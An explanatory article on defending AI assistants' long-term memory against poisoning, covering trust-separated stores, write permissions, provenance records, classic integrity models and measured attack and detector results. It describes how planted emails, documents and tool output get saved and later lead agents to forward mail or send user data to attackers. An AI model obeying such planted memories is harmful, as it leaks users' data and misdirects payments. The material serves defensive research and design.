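# Separate memory stores by trust level in AI assistants: read and write permissions, and the limits of the approach

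## How assistants store memories, and how false ones get in

Separating memory stores by trust level means dividing what an AI assistant remembers between conversations into separate stores for the user's own statements, facts that have passed a check, and material from searches, emails or other programs. Each store has its own rules on who may write to it and how the assistant may use its contents. The design is a defence against memory poisoning, an attack in which somebody gets false or hostile content saved in the assistant's memory so that it affects later conversations.

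An assistant's language model produces text in response to other text, called the prompt, and keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can remember a user's preferences because software around the model saves records, known as long-term memory, during one conversation and adds some of them to the prompt in later ones. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes this memory as a system of three parts, M = (S, W, R). The store S holds the saved records, the write function W turns the current conversation into a change to the store, and the retrieval function R takes a query and returns some of the records. A record may hold a fact about the user or the world, an account of how an earlier task went, or a procedure for the assistant to follow next time. Procedures are the most useful target for an attacker because the assistant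 carries them out step by step.

Assistants store memories in very different ways. For *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) built an email assistant and gave it four kinds of memory in turn. The simplest was a list of notes that the model updated through a tool and that the software included in full in every prompt. The second split past conversations into 512-character chunks and retrieved the eight closest in meaning to the user's latest message. The third was Mem0, an open-source memory system in which a second language model reads each exchange, extracts short facts and reconciles them with those already stored. The fourth had no separate store and kept the running history in the prompt, dropping the oldest part when it no longer fitted.

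In all of these, the retrieved text ends up in the prompt, next to the operator's instructions, the user's message and whatever the assistant's tools have returned, because the model has only one input. It reads that input as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and nothing in the sequence reliably separates instructions from information. Dash and colleagues add that when several sources share the prompt, a model cannot dependably tell which one a passage came from.

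This weakness makes possible indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the assistant reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Without memory, the damage usually ends with the conversation. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant without memory may leak one invoice, but one that saves the claim as a preference may forward every invoice from then on, long after the email has left the prompt.

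Saving hostile text to memory can also make the model trust it more. Assistants typically load retrieved memories into the system prompt, the block of standing instructions at the start of a session, and developers train models to trust that block more than a tool's output. Piet and colleagues point out that a hostile sentence in an email first reaches the model as a tool result, so any filter or training against commands in tool results applies to it. They note that these defences do not apply once the assistant has saved the sentence and loaded it again, because it is then in the most trusted part of the prompt.

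An ordinary injection has to be in the prompt each time it takes effect, whereas a poisoned record has to be written only once and then stays until someone deletes it or the software replaces it. Security practitioners interviewed for IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* expect the effects to surface weeks or months later. This is a forecast, mostly from people at security firms, one of whom says that attackers do not yet use the technique widely. The experiments measure persistence in sessions rather than days. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), several attacks kept a high success rate after five harmless interactions, and Piet and colleagues tested up to a hundred.

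### Four routes into the store

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which agents (assistants that can also use tools) write to memory. For each channel, they ask what triggers the write and who or what decides its content.

The most direct way for a user to create a memory is to tell the agent to remember something, which the agent then saves. A web page can contain the same kind of instruction, and because the model does not reliably separate instructions from data, it may follow that instruction as if it came from the user.

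Many agents also have a standing policy in the system prompt to save whatever seems relevant or important. The model checks all incoming content against this policy. These policies tend to be vague, so an attacker can write something that looks worth saving without having seen the exact wording.

A third write happens when the session closes or the conversation outgrows the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can read at once. The agent then summarises the history into long-term memory. It treats repetition as a sign of importance, so a claim that recurs in several places in different words is more likely to be kept. The attacker can also help trigger the summary by making the document long enough to fill the window while the hostile passage is still in it.

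After finishing an unfamiliar task or recovering from an error, some agents save the steps as a reusable skill. If outside content has added a malicious step to the task, the agent saves that step too. The problem can get worse in agents that refine their own skills, because they treat a run that finishes without an error as confirmation that the skill works and build later revisions on the malicious step.

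With an explicit instruction, the attacker dictates the text of the memory. In the other three channels, the assistant writes the memory in its own words, using material from several sources. A rule that only the user may say "remember this" would therefore block only the first of these four channels.

Attacks differ in how visible they are. Dash and colleagues call an attack strong-signal if the raw text contains a pattern that a detector could find, such as a command to save something, a command to act once the user says yes, or a claim repeated many times. Weak-signal attacks contain no command. They look like an ordinary fact, an office policy or the log of a successful job, and the agent saves them because they seem useful. For example, a false statement about how staff log in to a company network reads just like a true one. Detectors made for prompt injection miss weak-signal attacks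 more often, which is a major reason to check where a memory came from as well as its content.

### How often the attacks work

An attack on memory has to get through several stages, and published success rates don't all cover the same ones. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) separates writing (the content enters the store, perhaps reworded), retrieval (a later query brings it back) and use (it changes what the agent says or does). In *MemHarmBench* (2026), injected instructions redirected agents' decisions in 59.38% to 76.39% of eligible tests. Those tests covered only instructions that the agents had already retained, so the percentages exclude attempts that failed earlier.

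Getting an assistant to save a false memory does not seem very difficult, even in commercial products. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save fabricated memories about their users.

Dash and colleagues used a benchmark called MPBench to measure separately whether a hostile instruction gets written to memory and whether it influences the agent later. Each of the 3,240 test cases gives the agent a routine task in one of seven areas, including email, calendars, files and web browsing, and places one piece of hostile content in the task material. After the session, a language model acting as judge checks the memory store for a record that contains the attacker's instruction, word for word or in paraphrase. A new session then opens with a related question, and the judge checks whether the agent's answer or actions reflect the planted instruction. The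 team tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B.

OpenClaw saved the malicious content in 34.25% of cases and HERMES in 66.67%. Of the saved items, 17.40% affected a later session on OpenClaw and 64.70% on HERMES. These are unweighted averages across attack classes, five for OpenClaw and six for HERMES, which, unlike OpenClaw, writes its own skills. The planted content was saved and then changed a later session in roughly 5% of cases on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES, estimated by multiplying the two rates within each class and averaging the results.

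Both agents run the same model, so the gap must come from the software around it. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and it summarises into memory at a threshold of only 2,200 characters, which a hostile document easily reaches. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned record is present even when it is irrelevant to the conversation. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The gap is widest for a weak-signal attack that presents false facts as ordinary knowledge. OpenClaw saved 8.33% of these facts and HERMES saved 64.50%. This explanation fits the numbers well, but Dash and colleagues infer it from the two designs. They did not change one agent's settings and measure again, so how much each feature contributes to the gap is unknown.

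Two features of the benchmark limit how far its percentages generalize. It tested only one model, and for email, Slack and web browsing, it supplied the hostile content in a block marked as external data, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. A live agent would have fetched that content with a tool. Agents presumably saved some of it despite the plain warning in the prompt. A label that the model only reads gives much less assurance than one that the software enforces.

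Piet and colleagues tested whether a planted memory can trigger an attack after a delay. Their assistant can search and read an inbox and send, reply to and forward mail. The attacker only sends it one email. When the user asks the assistant to go through the inbox, content from that email enters long-term memory, and the user sees nothing odd. After up to a hundred harmless sessions, the user brings up one of five sensitive subjects (finance, health, tax, legal affairs or identity documents). The attack succeeds if the assistant then emails the user's information to the attacker.

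The team used an automated search to write the hostile emails. A language model proposed variants, and the search ran each against a copy of the assistant and kept the better ones, separately for each subject and each type of memory. The final tests used conversations with different templates and names. The search assumes an attacker who knows the system prompt, the tools and the type of memory but has no access to the model's weights. After a hundred harmless sessions, with no defence in place, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of tests on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory, and in 15% to 85% on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. With memory switched off, the rates were 5% and 0%. Each figure comes from about twenty test cases. When the team reshuffled the harmless conversations for two of the memory types, results varied widely from run to run (standard deviations of 43% and 33%).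 Small differences between memory types therefore mean little, but the tests show fairly clearly that a single email can still take effect a hundred sessions later.

In the newest measurement, from November 2026, Yang and colleagues tested the same attack on five open-source memory systems. They joined ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions, added one hostile passage to one tool result, and let the agent continue. The passage asked for something concrete, such as a small bank transfer or a recommendation for a particular hotel. The main results below are for agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the model. A run counts as affected if the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session.

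| Memory system | Runs in which the passage entered the store | Later sessions that retrieved it | Runs affected | Runs affected, passage tuned to the memory system | Runs affected, mixed tasks | Runs affected, mixed tasks after about 50 harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% | 47% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 13% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% | 38% | 0% |
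| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% | 32% | 22% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% | 60% | 45% |

Four of the five systems stored the passage almost every time. Mem0 stored it less often, possibly because the model that extracts its facts dropped the passage. For the other four, the outcome depended on what happened after the passage was stored. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session but answers queries with short extracted relations between things. In a banking run that the team inspected, its store held the hostile text word for word, but the query returned facts without it. In Memora, a harmless fact can link back to the session it came from, so retrieving that fact can also return the poisoned original.

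The agent did not always follow the attacker's passage after retrieving it. With the untuned passage, the agent did what the attacker wanted in about a quarter of the sessions that retrieved it, and in 14% with Mem0. That amounts to between 8% and 21% of all later sessions. Tuning the passage raised the highest of these overall rates to 46%, mostly by making the agent more likely to obey what it retrieved. On Letta, the share of retrievals that led to the attacker's goal rose from 24% to 64%.

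Yang and colleagues also tracked how planted instructions are copied into new memories. An agent that retrieves a planted instruction and acts on it may then write a summary of the session, which is stored as a new record containing the same instruction. With the untuned passage, 13% to 32% of the sessions that retrieved any poison retrieved both the original and a copy. The copy looks like the assistant's own experience. It would remain in memory if the original were deleted, or if the system distrusted tool results but not the assistant's summaries of them.

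The last column of the table shows that the attack can weaken when the memory already holds about fifty harmless conversations. The systems still saved the passage about as often, but it competed with many more records for retrieval, and on Letta it had no later effect at all. Piet and colleagues found no such decline over a hundred sessions. The results probably differ because their test ended with a message on the subject the attacker had prepared the email for, while the newer benchmark used whatever tasks happened to come next. Persistence therefore depends heavily on whether a later conversation leads the system to retrieve the record. An attacker who can guess a subject the user will eventually discuss, such as tax, does not need it to come up often.

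### Three kinds of attacker

The three experiments that report figures for whole agents, by Dash and colleagues, Piet and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues, assume an attacker who writes content that the assistant will read but who cannot speak as the user or access the store directly. Other attackers have more access. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) groups attacks by how much access the attacker has, which shows where separate stores can help.

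Someone with direct access to the database can insert false records. The survey cites AgentPoison, a 2024 attack that corrupted less than 0.1% of the records and reached its goal in at least 80% of tests. Separate stores do little to stop this kind of attacker, because anyone who can edit a record can usually also change its label or move it into the store for verified facts. The remedies are the same as for any database: access controls, logs, backups, and signatures that expose tampering.

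A user of a shared system has no such access and can only send chat messages. In MINJA, a 2025 attack that the survey also covers, the attacker used only ordinary queries to make an agent write malicious records, which it later retrieved when answering other people's questions. Trust levels only partly help, because the label "a user said this" fits both the attacker's and the victim's records. The label becomes useful if it also names the user and the software keeps one user's claims out of another's conversations.

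The design is meant to defend against attackers who write outside content. They need no account or password, only a page or an email that the assistant will open. The boundary between outside content and user input is sometimes unclear. Microsoft, for example, found web links that fill in the user's message in advance. Usually, though, the software can track whether a passage came from a tool or from the user, which the model cannot determine from the text. A memory system can record that source when it saves a memory and attach rules to it.

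## Three stores, their write permissions and the rules for reading them

Once software records where a memory came from, it can sort memories into three stores. User claims are the user's statements, saved as claims rather than as established facts. Verified facts have passed a defined check, such as a comparison with a company's billing system. Tool-provided data comes from searches, documents, emails, databases or other programs.

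Suppose a software company refunds cancelled licences in full for enterprise customers and at half price for everyone else. In March, a customer tells the company's customer-service assistant that her firm has an enterprise account. A check of the billing system shows that the firm is on the standard plan and has a bank account on file. A week later, an email arrives, apparently from the firm's finance department, asking the company to pay all future refunds into a new bank account. In April, the customer cancels a licence and asks for a refund. The assistant has good reason to remember the customer's claim, the billing record and the email, but it should not use the claim to set the amount of the refund or the email to decide where to send the money.

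### Who may write to each store

The permissions below combine rules from several recent research designs with older principles from computer security. Promoting a memory here means copying it into the store for verified facts after a check, while leaving the original where it was.

| Writer | User claims | Verified facts | Tool-provided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated user | Create, change and delete own claims | Ask for a check, correction or deletion | Delete records from own conversations |
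| The assistant | Create, from the user's own messages only | Nominate a record for a check | Create notes and summaries |
| Tools | Nothing | Nothing | Create; add newer versions of own results |
| Verification process | Read | Create, replace and delete; promote from the other two stores | Read |
| Operator | Delete | Approve the checks; delete | Delete; decide which tools may write |

These permissions work only if software outside the model enforces them. The model can request a save, but the software selects the store based on the channel the content came through, not its wording. An email containing the words "the user has confirmed this" is therefore still treated as an email. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a memory system called TMA-NM, in which a monitor program labels every write by its channel: user input, the output of an authenticated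 tool, the assistant's own writing, or untrusted outside content.

The assistant may not write verified facts, because anyone who could influence the model's text could then write them too. Its summaries are harder to place, since they mix sources. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design modelled on how operating systems protect a computer's memory, gives derived memory the lowest authority among its inputs and allows its use only where every input may be used. A summary made only from the customer's messages can therefore be stored with user claims, but one written while the finance email was in the prompt belongs with tool-provided data. A working assistant nearly always has some tool output in its prompt, so most of what the model writes goes into the least trusted store.

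The wording of a saved user claim also matters. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, assistants' saved notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had, and editing those notes made the assistants rely on the claim less in a new session. The record in the example should therefore read "the customer said that her firm has an enterprise account" rather than "the firm has an enterprise account", and ideally include her own sentence.

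Even data from the company's own billing database goes into the store for tool-provided data and becomes verified fact only after a check, because a trustworthy program can return untrustworthy text. A billing record may include a company name or a comment that the customer typed in. Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *Memlineage* that software can prove that a result came from a particular tool even though an attacker influenced what the tool returned. A check that copies only the plan name and the payment status leaves out the comment.

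Users can delete their own claims but must request the deletion of verified facts. Otherwise a customer could remove the record that she has already received a refund. Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, records each deletion with a signed marker that identifies the removed entry and the reason, so an attacker cannot delete entries without leaving a trace.

### What a record contains

Sorting memories into stores takes little more than an origin label. Deciding later how to use them, or cleaning up after an attack, takes more information. A record needs six fields:

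- the content, preferably in the source's own words
- the origin label, set by the software
- the scope, meaning whose conversations and which tasks may use the record
- the time of the event, when the thing described happened or became true
- the time of saving
- the parent records from which the assistant derived this one

A newer entry can describe an earlier state than an older one. Suppose the customer says in April that her firm upgraded in January, and the last billing check was in March. Her claim is the newer record, but the billing check describes a later state, so a system that always used the latest entry would wrongly rely on her claim.

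Louck's records hold the content, origin, scope and time of writing, along with a permission that limits what the record may justify. Ouyang and Hou's longer records name the author and include fingerprints (hashes) of the source data and of the prompt at the time of writing. They also list the parent records, each with a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly it influenced the new entry. A digital signature covers all of these fields, so changing a label afterwards breaks the signature.

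Parent records are most useful once a source turns out to be malicious. If the finance email was a forgery, the company has to find every summary that repeats the new bank details. *ClawMMU* does this with counters. Each piece of memory stores the counter values of its sources, and revoking a source raises that source's counter. The software can then identify anything built on the old value as invalid.

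### How the assistant may use each store

An assistant also needs rules for how the software puts memories back into the prompt, which write permissions don't cover. Zep's *Memory security best practices*, a guide for developers who use the company's memory software, advises against the common practice of loading memories into the system prompt. It recommends treating every retrieved item as untrusted data and sending it through the least privileged channel that the model's provider documents. Its central rule is that memory is "evidence for a decision", not an instruction, a permission or an authorisation.

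The advice on where to place memories varies by provider. For OpenAI's models, memories that the software loads in advance go into an ordinary user message. For Anthropic's models, Zep recommends that the model fetch memories through a real tool call if those memories may contain outside content, because Anthropic says its models treat tool results with the most scepticism. A tool call may be too slow for a voice assistant, which can use a user message instead, though Zep considers this weaker. No channel makes the text safe, and Zep reports no measurements of how much placement helps.

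In a three-store design, even verified facts stay out of the system prompt, because checking that a plan name matches the billing system does not turn the record into an instruction. The software distinguishes the stores by how it marks their contents. MemLineage puts each retrieved entry between opening and closing markers that state its identifier and trust level. Software that later decides whether to approve an action reads those markers directly instead of asking the model which memories it used.

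The prompt has room for only a few memories, so the stores compete for places. In a single ranked list, an attacker who gets ten versions of the same false statement saved could push out the one billing record that contradicts it. Giving each store a fixed number of places prevents that. Out of eight places, for instance, three might go to user claims, three to verified facts and two to tool-provided data. The right split depends on the task, and a research assistant would need far more places for documents. The database has to filter by source during the search because, as Zep warns, if an application removes unwanted sources only after retrieving a mixed list, they may already have filled the places. Zep's default call for fetching a user's context doesn't accept such a filter, so developers who want one have to use the search function or attach an access policy to the key.

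When stores conflict, the assistant should choose between them by subject, because a fixed ranking, though simpler, gives wrong answers. The user's latest statement settles preferences and intentions, and a verified fact settles plans, payments and entitlements. If a customer says she now prefers email to phone calls, her statement should override a contact preference that someone verified last year. If she says she is on the enterprise plan, the assistant should rely on the billing record. If the change she reports happened after the last check, the assistant should run the check again. Tool-provided data overrides neither user statements nor verified facts, though a contradiction is a good reason to ask the user or look again. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), another research design, groups claims about the same subject to make conflicts visible.

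The stores also differ in how the assistant may use their contents. It may use a user claim to personalise an answer or to take an action that depends only on the user's wishes, such as switching to French. It may use a verified fact to confirm that a condition for an action is met. It may use tool-provided data in an answer that names the source, but not as the only grounds for an action with effects outside the conversation. A check outside the model, called an action gate, has to enforce this limit.

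Zep gives developers a stricter rule for sensitive values, which is to take them from an authenticated system of record when the assistant acts and never copy them from memory. Under this rule, the assistant should not fill in a payment form with a remembered bank account number, even one from the store for verified facts. This seems right, because a fact may have changed since it was last verified. The store is still useful for answering ordinary questions, noticing contradictions and knowing which system to consult.

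### One database or three

A single database can hold all three stores if every record has a reliable label and every read and write passes through a filter that applies the rules for that label. Lin and colleagues studied a related problem, in which an assistant retrieved one user's memories for another. In their experiments with synthetic users, any one of three measures could stop the leak: separate partitions, a filter on the owner's label, or a check on the retrieved text. Those tests concerned ownership rather than trust levels, but the mechanism is the same.

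Labels have to follow the content through processing. When developers attach source information to text they add to Zep, the software copies it to the facts and summaries it extracts from that text. It does not copy labels from messages in a conversation thread, so developers cannot use those labels to filter the facts extracted from the messages. Customers can also write these labels, so Zep advises setting them in application code and not accepting them from the model.

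Physical separation mainly protects against mistakes. A query that omits the filter returns everything in a shared database, but a program can't read a separate database without its password. Separate stores also keep routine merging from combining a claim and a verified fact into one record, and they can have different backups, encryption keys and retention periods. However, the system has to track parent records across databases and search all of them to delete a source.

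Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance, *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, tells developers to divide memory by session, user, customer organisation, agent or group. AWS's memory service stores records under path-like names, and the access policy on each agent's account limits which paths the agent can reach. If the agent mistakenly constructs a path outside those limits, the authorisation system refuses the request. AWS allows shared areas, such as a product knowledge base, if someone has designed and authorised them.

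These divisions stop one customer's poisoned memory from reaching another customer, but they don't separate memories by trust level. A customer's claims, billing record and emails can all sit under the same path. Developers could add a path for each trust level and use the same access policies to stop the model's account from writing to the path for verified facts.

AWS also recommends storing a keyed checksum with sensitive records and recomputing it at every read, and it lists catching poisoning attempts among the benefits. The checksum can detect direct edits to the database, but not hostile content that the assistant itself saved, because that record gets a valid checksum like any other. Ouyang and Hou make the same point about signatures, which prove who wrote an entry but not what the writer based it on.

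### Older models behind the rules

Computer scientists worked out most of these rules in the 1970s and 1980s, for military and commercial systems. Kenneth Biba set out the best-known model of integrity in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Existing military models controlled who could read secret information, and Biba wanted equivalent control over who could alter information. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs read it, but emergency logistics planning depends on it, so nearly everyone should be able to read it, but very few people should be able to change it.

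The model gives every subject s (a running program) and every object o (a file or other container) an integrity level, written il. Biba's strict policy has two main rules:

- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)
- s may change o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

A program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to places no more trustworthy than itself. When a program passes information from one object to another, the second object therefore cannot be more trusted than the first. The same holds at every step, so untrusted information cannot reach a more trusted object, however many programs handle it.

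The low-water-mark policy keeps the rule on changes but lets a program read anything. After each read, the program's level drops to the lower of its own and the object's:

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

The MITRE report describes drawbacks of both policies. The strict policy makes many objects unreadable. Under the low-water mark, a program can lock itself out of files it needs by reading less trusted data, and the only remedy is to restart it. An assistant would have the same problems. Under the strict policy, an assistant working at the level of verified facts could not open the finance email. Under the low-water mark, it could read the email, but for the rest of the session it could save only to the store for tool-provided data.

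Biba also considered lowering the level of the object that a program modifies. He rejected this for ordinary computer systems because it reveals improper changes without preventing them, and because careless programs would eventually reduce everything to the lowest level. *ClawMMU*'s rule for derived memory is similar, but the assistant creates a new record and leaves the trusted original intact, which largely resolves Biba's first objection. The second remains a problem for everything the assistant writes itself.

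The verification process does not fit the strict policy because, to check the customer's claim against the billing system, it must read the claim, which is less trustworthy than the store it writes to. Clark and Wilson addressed this kind of case in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They observed that businesses protect their accounts mainly by controlling which procedures can change them. In their model, only certified procedures may alter trusted data, and each user may run only specified procedures on specified data. A certified procedure may accept untrusted input if it either rejects each possible input or turns it into valid trusted data. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

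The permission table's column for verified facts follows this model closely. The verification process is the certified procedure, and the operator approves the checks but does not enter facts by hand. Certification is the hard part. A program that compares a plan name with a billing entry can meet Clark and Wilson's standard, but a language model that judges whether an email sounds genuine cannot, because nobody can show that it responds correctly to every possible email.

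### Three meanings of "trust"

Biba's report defines integrity as keeping to a standard of behaviour, whether or not the standard is good. Writers on AI memory often use "trust" more loosely, for three separate things: who said something, whether it is true, and whether it may authorise an action. In the billing example, software can establish for certain that the customer made the claim about her account, but the claim may still be false. The finance email may state the firm's new bank details correctly without giving the company authority to pay into that account. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting persistent memory, states, "Trust denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness." *SAFE-Mem* describes the main danger as misattributed authority, in which a claim from elsewhere is later mistaken for the user's own decision.

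The three stores therefore do not have a single ranking with verified facts at the top. The customer knows best how she wants the company to contact her, but she is a poor authority on whether she is entitled to a full refund. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) supplied the mathematics for this kind of arrangement. Denning's model has five parts, (N, P, SC, ⊕, →). N is the set of places that hold information, P the set of processes that move it, and SC the set of security classes. The operator ⊕ gives the class of information made from two sources, and the relation → states which classes may flow into which. In a lattice, any two classes have a well-defined combination, even if neither ranks above the other. Biba's integrity levels have this structure too, because each consists of a rank and a set of subject areas such as logistics or budget control.

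Each source could have a list of subjects on which it counts as an authority. The customer would be an authority on their preferences and intentions, the billing system on plans and payments, and the email on nothing. A memory made from several sources would keep only the subjects they share, which is safe but can be too strict. For example, a sentence saying that the customer prefers email and is on the standard plan would not be authoritative on either subject. *SAFE-Mem* handles text in smaller units. It links each claim to its source sentences and limits the claim's authority to that of its weakest source, so the two halves of such a sentence can keep separate labels.

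Recent designs use simpler scales, and they disagree on where some content belongs:

| Content | Ouyang and Hou | Louck | *ClawMMU* |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Trusted (0) | User: may justify actions | Policy, the highest level |
| Result from an approved tool | Semi-trusted source, with no level of its own | Trusted tool: may justify actions | Evidence, the lowest level |
| Web page or outside document | External (3) | Untrusted: may not justify actions | Evidence |
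| Assistant's note based on trusted records | Derived-trusted (1) | Assistant: may inform | Lowest level among its inputs |
| Assistant's note based on outside content | Derived-untrusted (2) | Untrusted: may not justify actions | Evidence |

MemLineage's four levels mostly describe how a record was created, while TMA-NM maps four origins to three permissions, which Louck calls "act", "inform" and "none". The name "none" is slightly misleading, because an answer may still mention an untrusted memory together with its source. The limits of "inform" are also not entirely clear, because the published procedure for approving actions checks only for untrusted memories and does not mention the assistant's own notes.

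The designs differ most in how much they trust tool output. In TMA-NM, a billing record could justify a refund if the billing system is on an approved list and every input to the query was trusted. *ClawMMU* would give the same record the trust level of a web page.

All three give the user's messages the highest trust level, which suits a personal assistant that should protect its user. A customer-service assistant must also handle customers who lie. Louck's guarantees assume that the attacker does not control the channel through which the user authorises actions, so they don't cover a dishonest customer. MemLineage comes closer to a solution because it also has rules for individual parts of an action. In Ouyang and Hou's example, a trusted bill or a fresh request from the user may determine who receives a payment, but an item on an outside to-do list may not. A similar rule could let only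 the billing system determine which plan a customer has.

### The refund request under these rules

With these rules in place, the assistant's three memories allow it to do different things when the customer returns in April.

| Memory | What the assistant saves | What it may say | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's claim to an enterprise account | Her words and the date, as a user claim | That she mentioned an enterprise account, but the company's records show the standard plan | Ask for a new billing check |
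| Billing record showing the standard plan | The plan and the date of the check, as a verified fact | Which plan the firm was on at that date | Propose a half refund, once the billing system confirms the plan |
| Email with new bank details | The text, sender and date, as tool-provided data | That someone has asked for a change of bank details | Ask the customer about it; no payment to the new account and no change to the one on file |

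The assistant retrieves all three memories and sees that the claim conflicts with the billing record. The verified fact takes precedence because the subject is an entitlement, but the check is a month old and the firm may have upgraded since. The assistant therefore queries the billing system again to confirm the plan and the bank account on file. If the firm is still on the standard plan, the assistant proposes a half refund to the existing account and mentions the email.

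The customer may reply that the new bank details are correct. The software saves this as a user claim, which is better evidence than the email because it came through her authenticated session. But someone who had taken over her login could say the same thing, so the company still has to follow its usual procedure, such as calling a number it already has, before it changes the account on file.

At the end of the session, the assistant may write a summary stating that the customer has an enterprise account and wants refunds paid into the new account. The email was in the prompt at the time, so the software files the summary with tool-provided data. If the customer asks for another refund in June, the assistant can use the summary to recall the discussion, but not to raise the amount or redirect the payment.

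## The view that memories can be judged when they are read

The rules for the refund depend on software that labels every memory, prevents the model from writing to one of the stores, and blocks some actions. A developer could avoid building most of this software by keeping all memories in one store and judging each one when the assistant retrieves it. The assistant's own model can judge the memory, given its source, or a separate filter can examine the text.

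This is easy to add to an existing product because the database and tools don't have to change. In a simple version, which *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses as a baseline, the software gives the retrieved memories to a second language model, such as GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, and passes on only what that model returns. Every memory also remains usable. If the finance department's email is genuine, an assistant that judges it correctly can act on it at once, whereas the three-store design would always require confirmation.

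The best argument for judging content is that trusted sources can supply falsehoods. An origin label records how a memory arrived, which doesn't help if a billing clerk entered the wrong plan or an attacker broke into the billing system. Louck acknowledges that a compromised trusted channel produces memories wrongly labelled as trusted. Noticing that the billing record contradicts the customer's invoices requires examining the record's content.

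Content checks can also be useful when there is no attacker. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that stores a verifier's scores with each memory and uses them to decide what to retrieve, merge or archive. The system beat the strongest rival memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 7.9 percentage points on web tasks. The benchmarks measured ordinary task success rather than resistance to attack, but a developer might want the scores just to improve task success.

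### Source labels and trained caution

When the assistant's own model judges a memory, the software first retrieves the memory, adds a line stating its source, and puts both into the prompt. The model has a standing instruction to treat retrieved memories as information and never as commands. It then writes an answer or requests a tool call, which the software carries out.

Developers also train models to behave this way. OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy in 2024, in which the operator's system prompt outranks the user's message, and both outrank text from tools. The model trains on examples where instructions at different levels conflict, and learns to follow the higher one. Another method trains the model to separate instructions from data. The software reserves special markers for the data part of the prompt and strips them from outside text, so an attacker can't fake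 the end of that part. The training examples include commands planted in the data, paired with answers that don't follow them.

Both methods teach a model whose instructions to follow. They help less with a false fact, which can mislead the model without giving it an instruction. They also depend on the software putting memories in the right place, because a memory loaded into the system prompt gets the highest priority.

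*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested labels and instructions on stored memories. The agent has a memory, an email tool and a document repository. The repository contains a false compliance memo, put there by the attacker, that requires a copy of every outgoing email to go to an outside auditor. In the first session, the user asks the agent to look up compliance rules and save them. Two unrelated sessions follow. In the fourth, the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update. The attack succeeds if the agent sends an email to the attacker's address.

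With no defence, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1 each sent the email in all 50 runs. Leong then had the software put a label before the recalled rule, saying it came from sandboxed memory and had not been validated. Both models still sent the email in all 50 runs. In another version, the system prompt said that memory was untrusted, that the models must not act on forwarding rules found there, and that they could send email only to addresses the user had just given. GPT-5.1 followed these instructions in all 50 runs and GPT-4.1-mini in none.

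An explicit ban can therefore work where a label fails, but only with some models. Leong also gave a similar set of rules to nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The rules made no difference to the seven models whose vulnerability Leong could reproduce, and all 280 of their runs ended with an email to the attacker. Leong picked the nine because they were vulnerable in earlier screening, and used the same memo throughout, so the result shows that prompt rules can fail completely, but not how often they fail in general.

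The benchmark by Dash and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since agents saved harmful memories even though much of the hostile content carried warnings. The published rates combine labelled and unlabelled content, but even OpenClaw, the more cautious of the two agents, saved 67.89% of the commands designed to take effect once the user says yes. After the user says yes, the prompt contains a real approval, and the model can't learn from a label on the command what the user meant to approve.

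The model reads a source label in its prompt as more text, so the label can make a reply more or less likely but can't block a tool call. If the model still requests an email to the attacker, the software sends it without checking the label. By contrast, the operating system enforces file permissions by checking each request a program makes and refusing the forbidden ones. A source label works as a permission only if software outside the model checks it before carrying out a tool call.

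### Detectors and trust scores

A separate filter does not rely on the assistant to restrain itself. Dash and colleagues took four filters designed for prompt injection and tested them on the material an agent reads before it saves anything. They then retrained or adapted three of the filters for memory poisoning, and reported the results separately for strong-signal attacks and the less conspicuous weak-signal ones.

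| Filter | Attacks caught | False alarms | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
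| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor, which uses a language model with 70 billion parameters as its guard, did best, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But most of what an assistant reads is harmless. If one item in a thousand were hostile, PromptArmor would raise about fifteen false alarms for every attack it caught.

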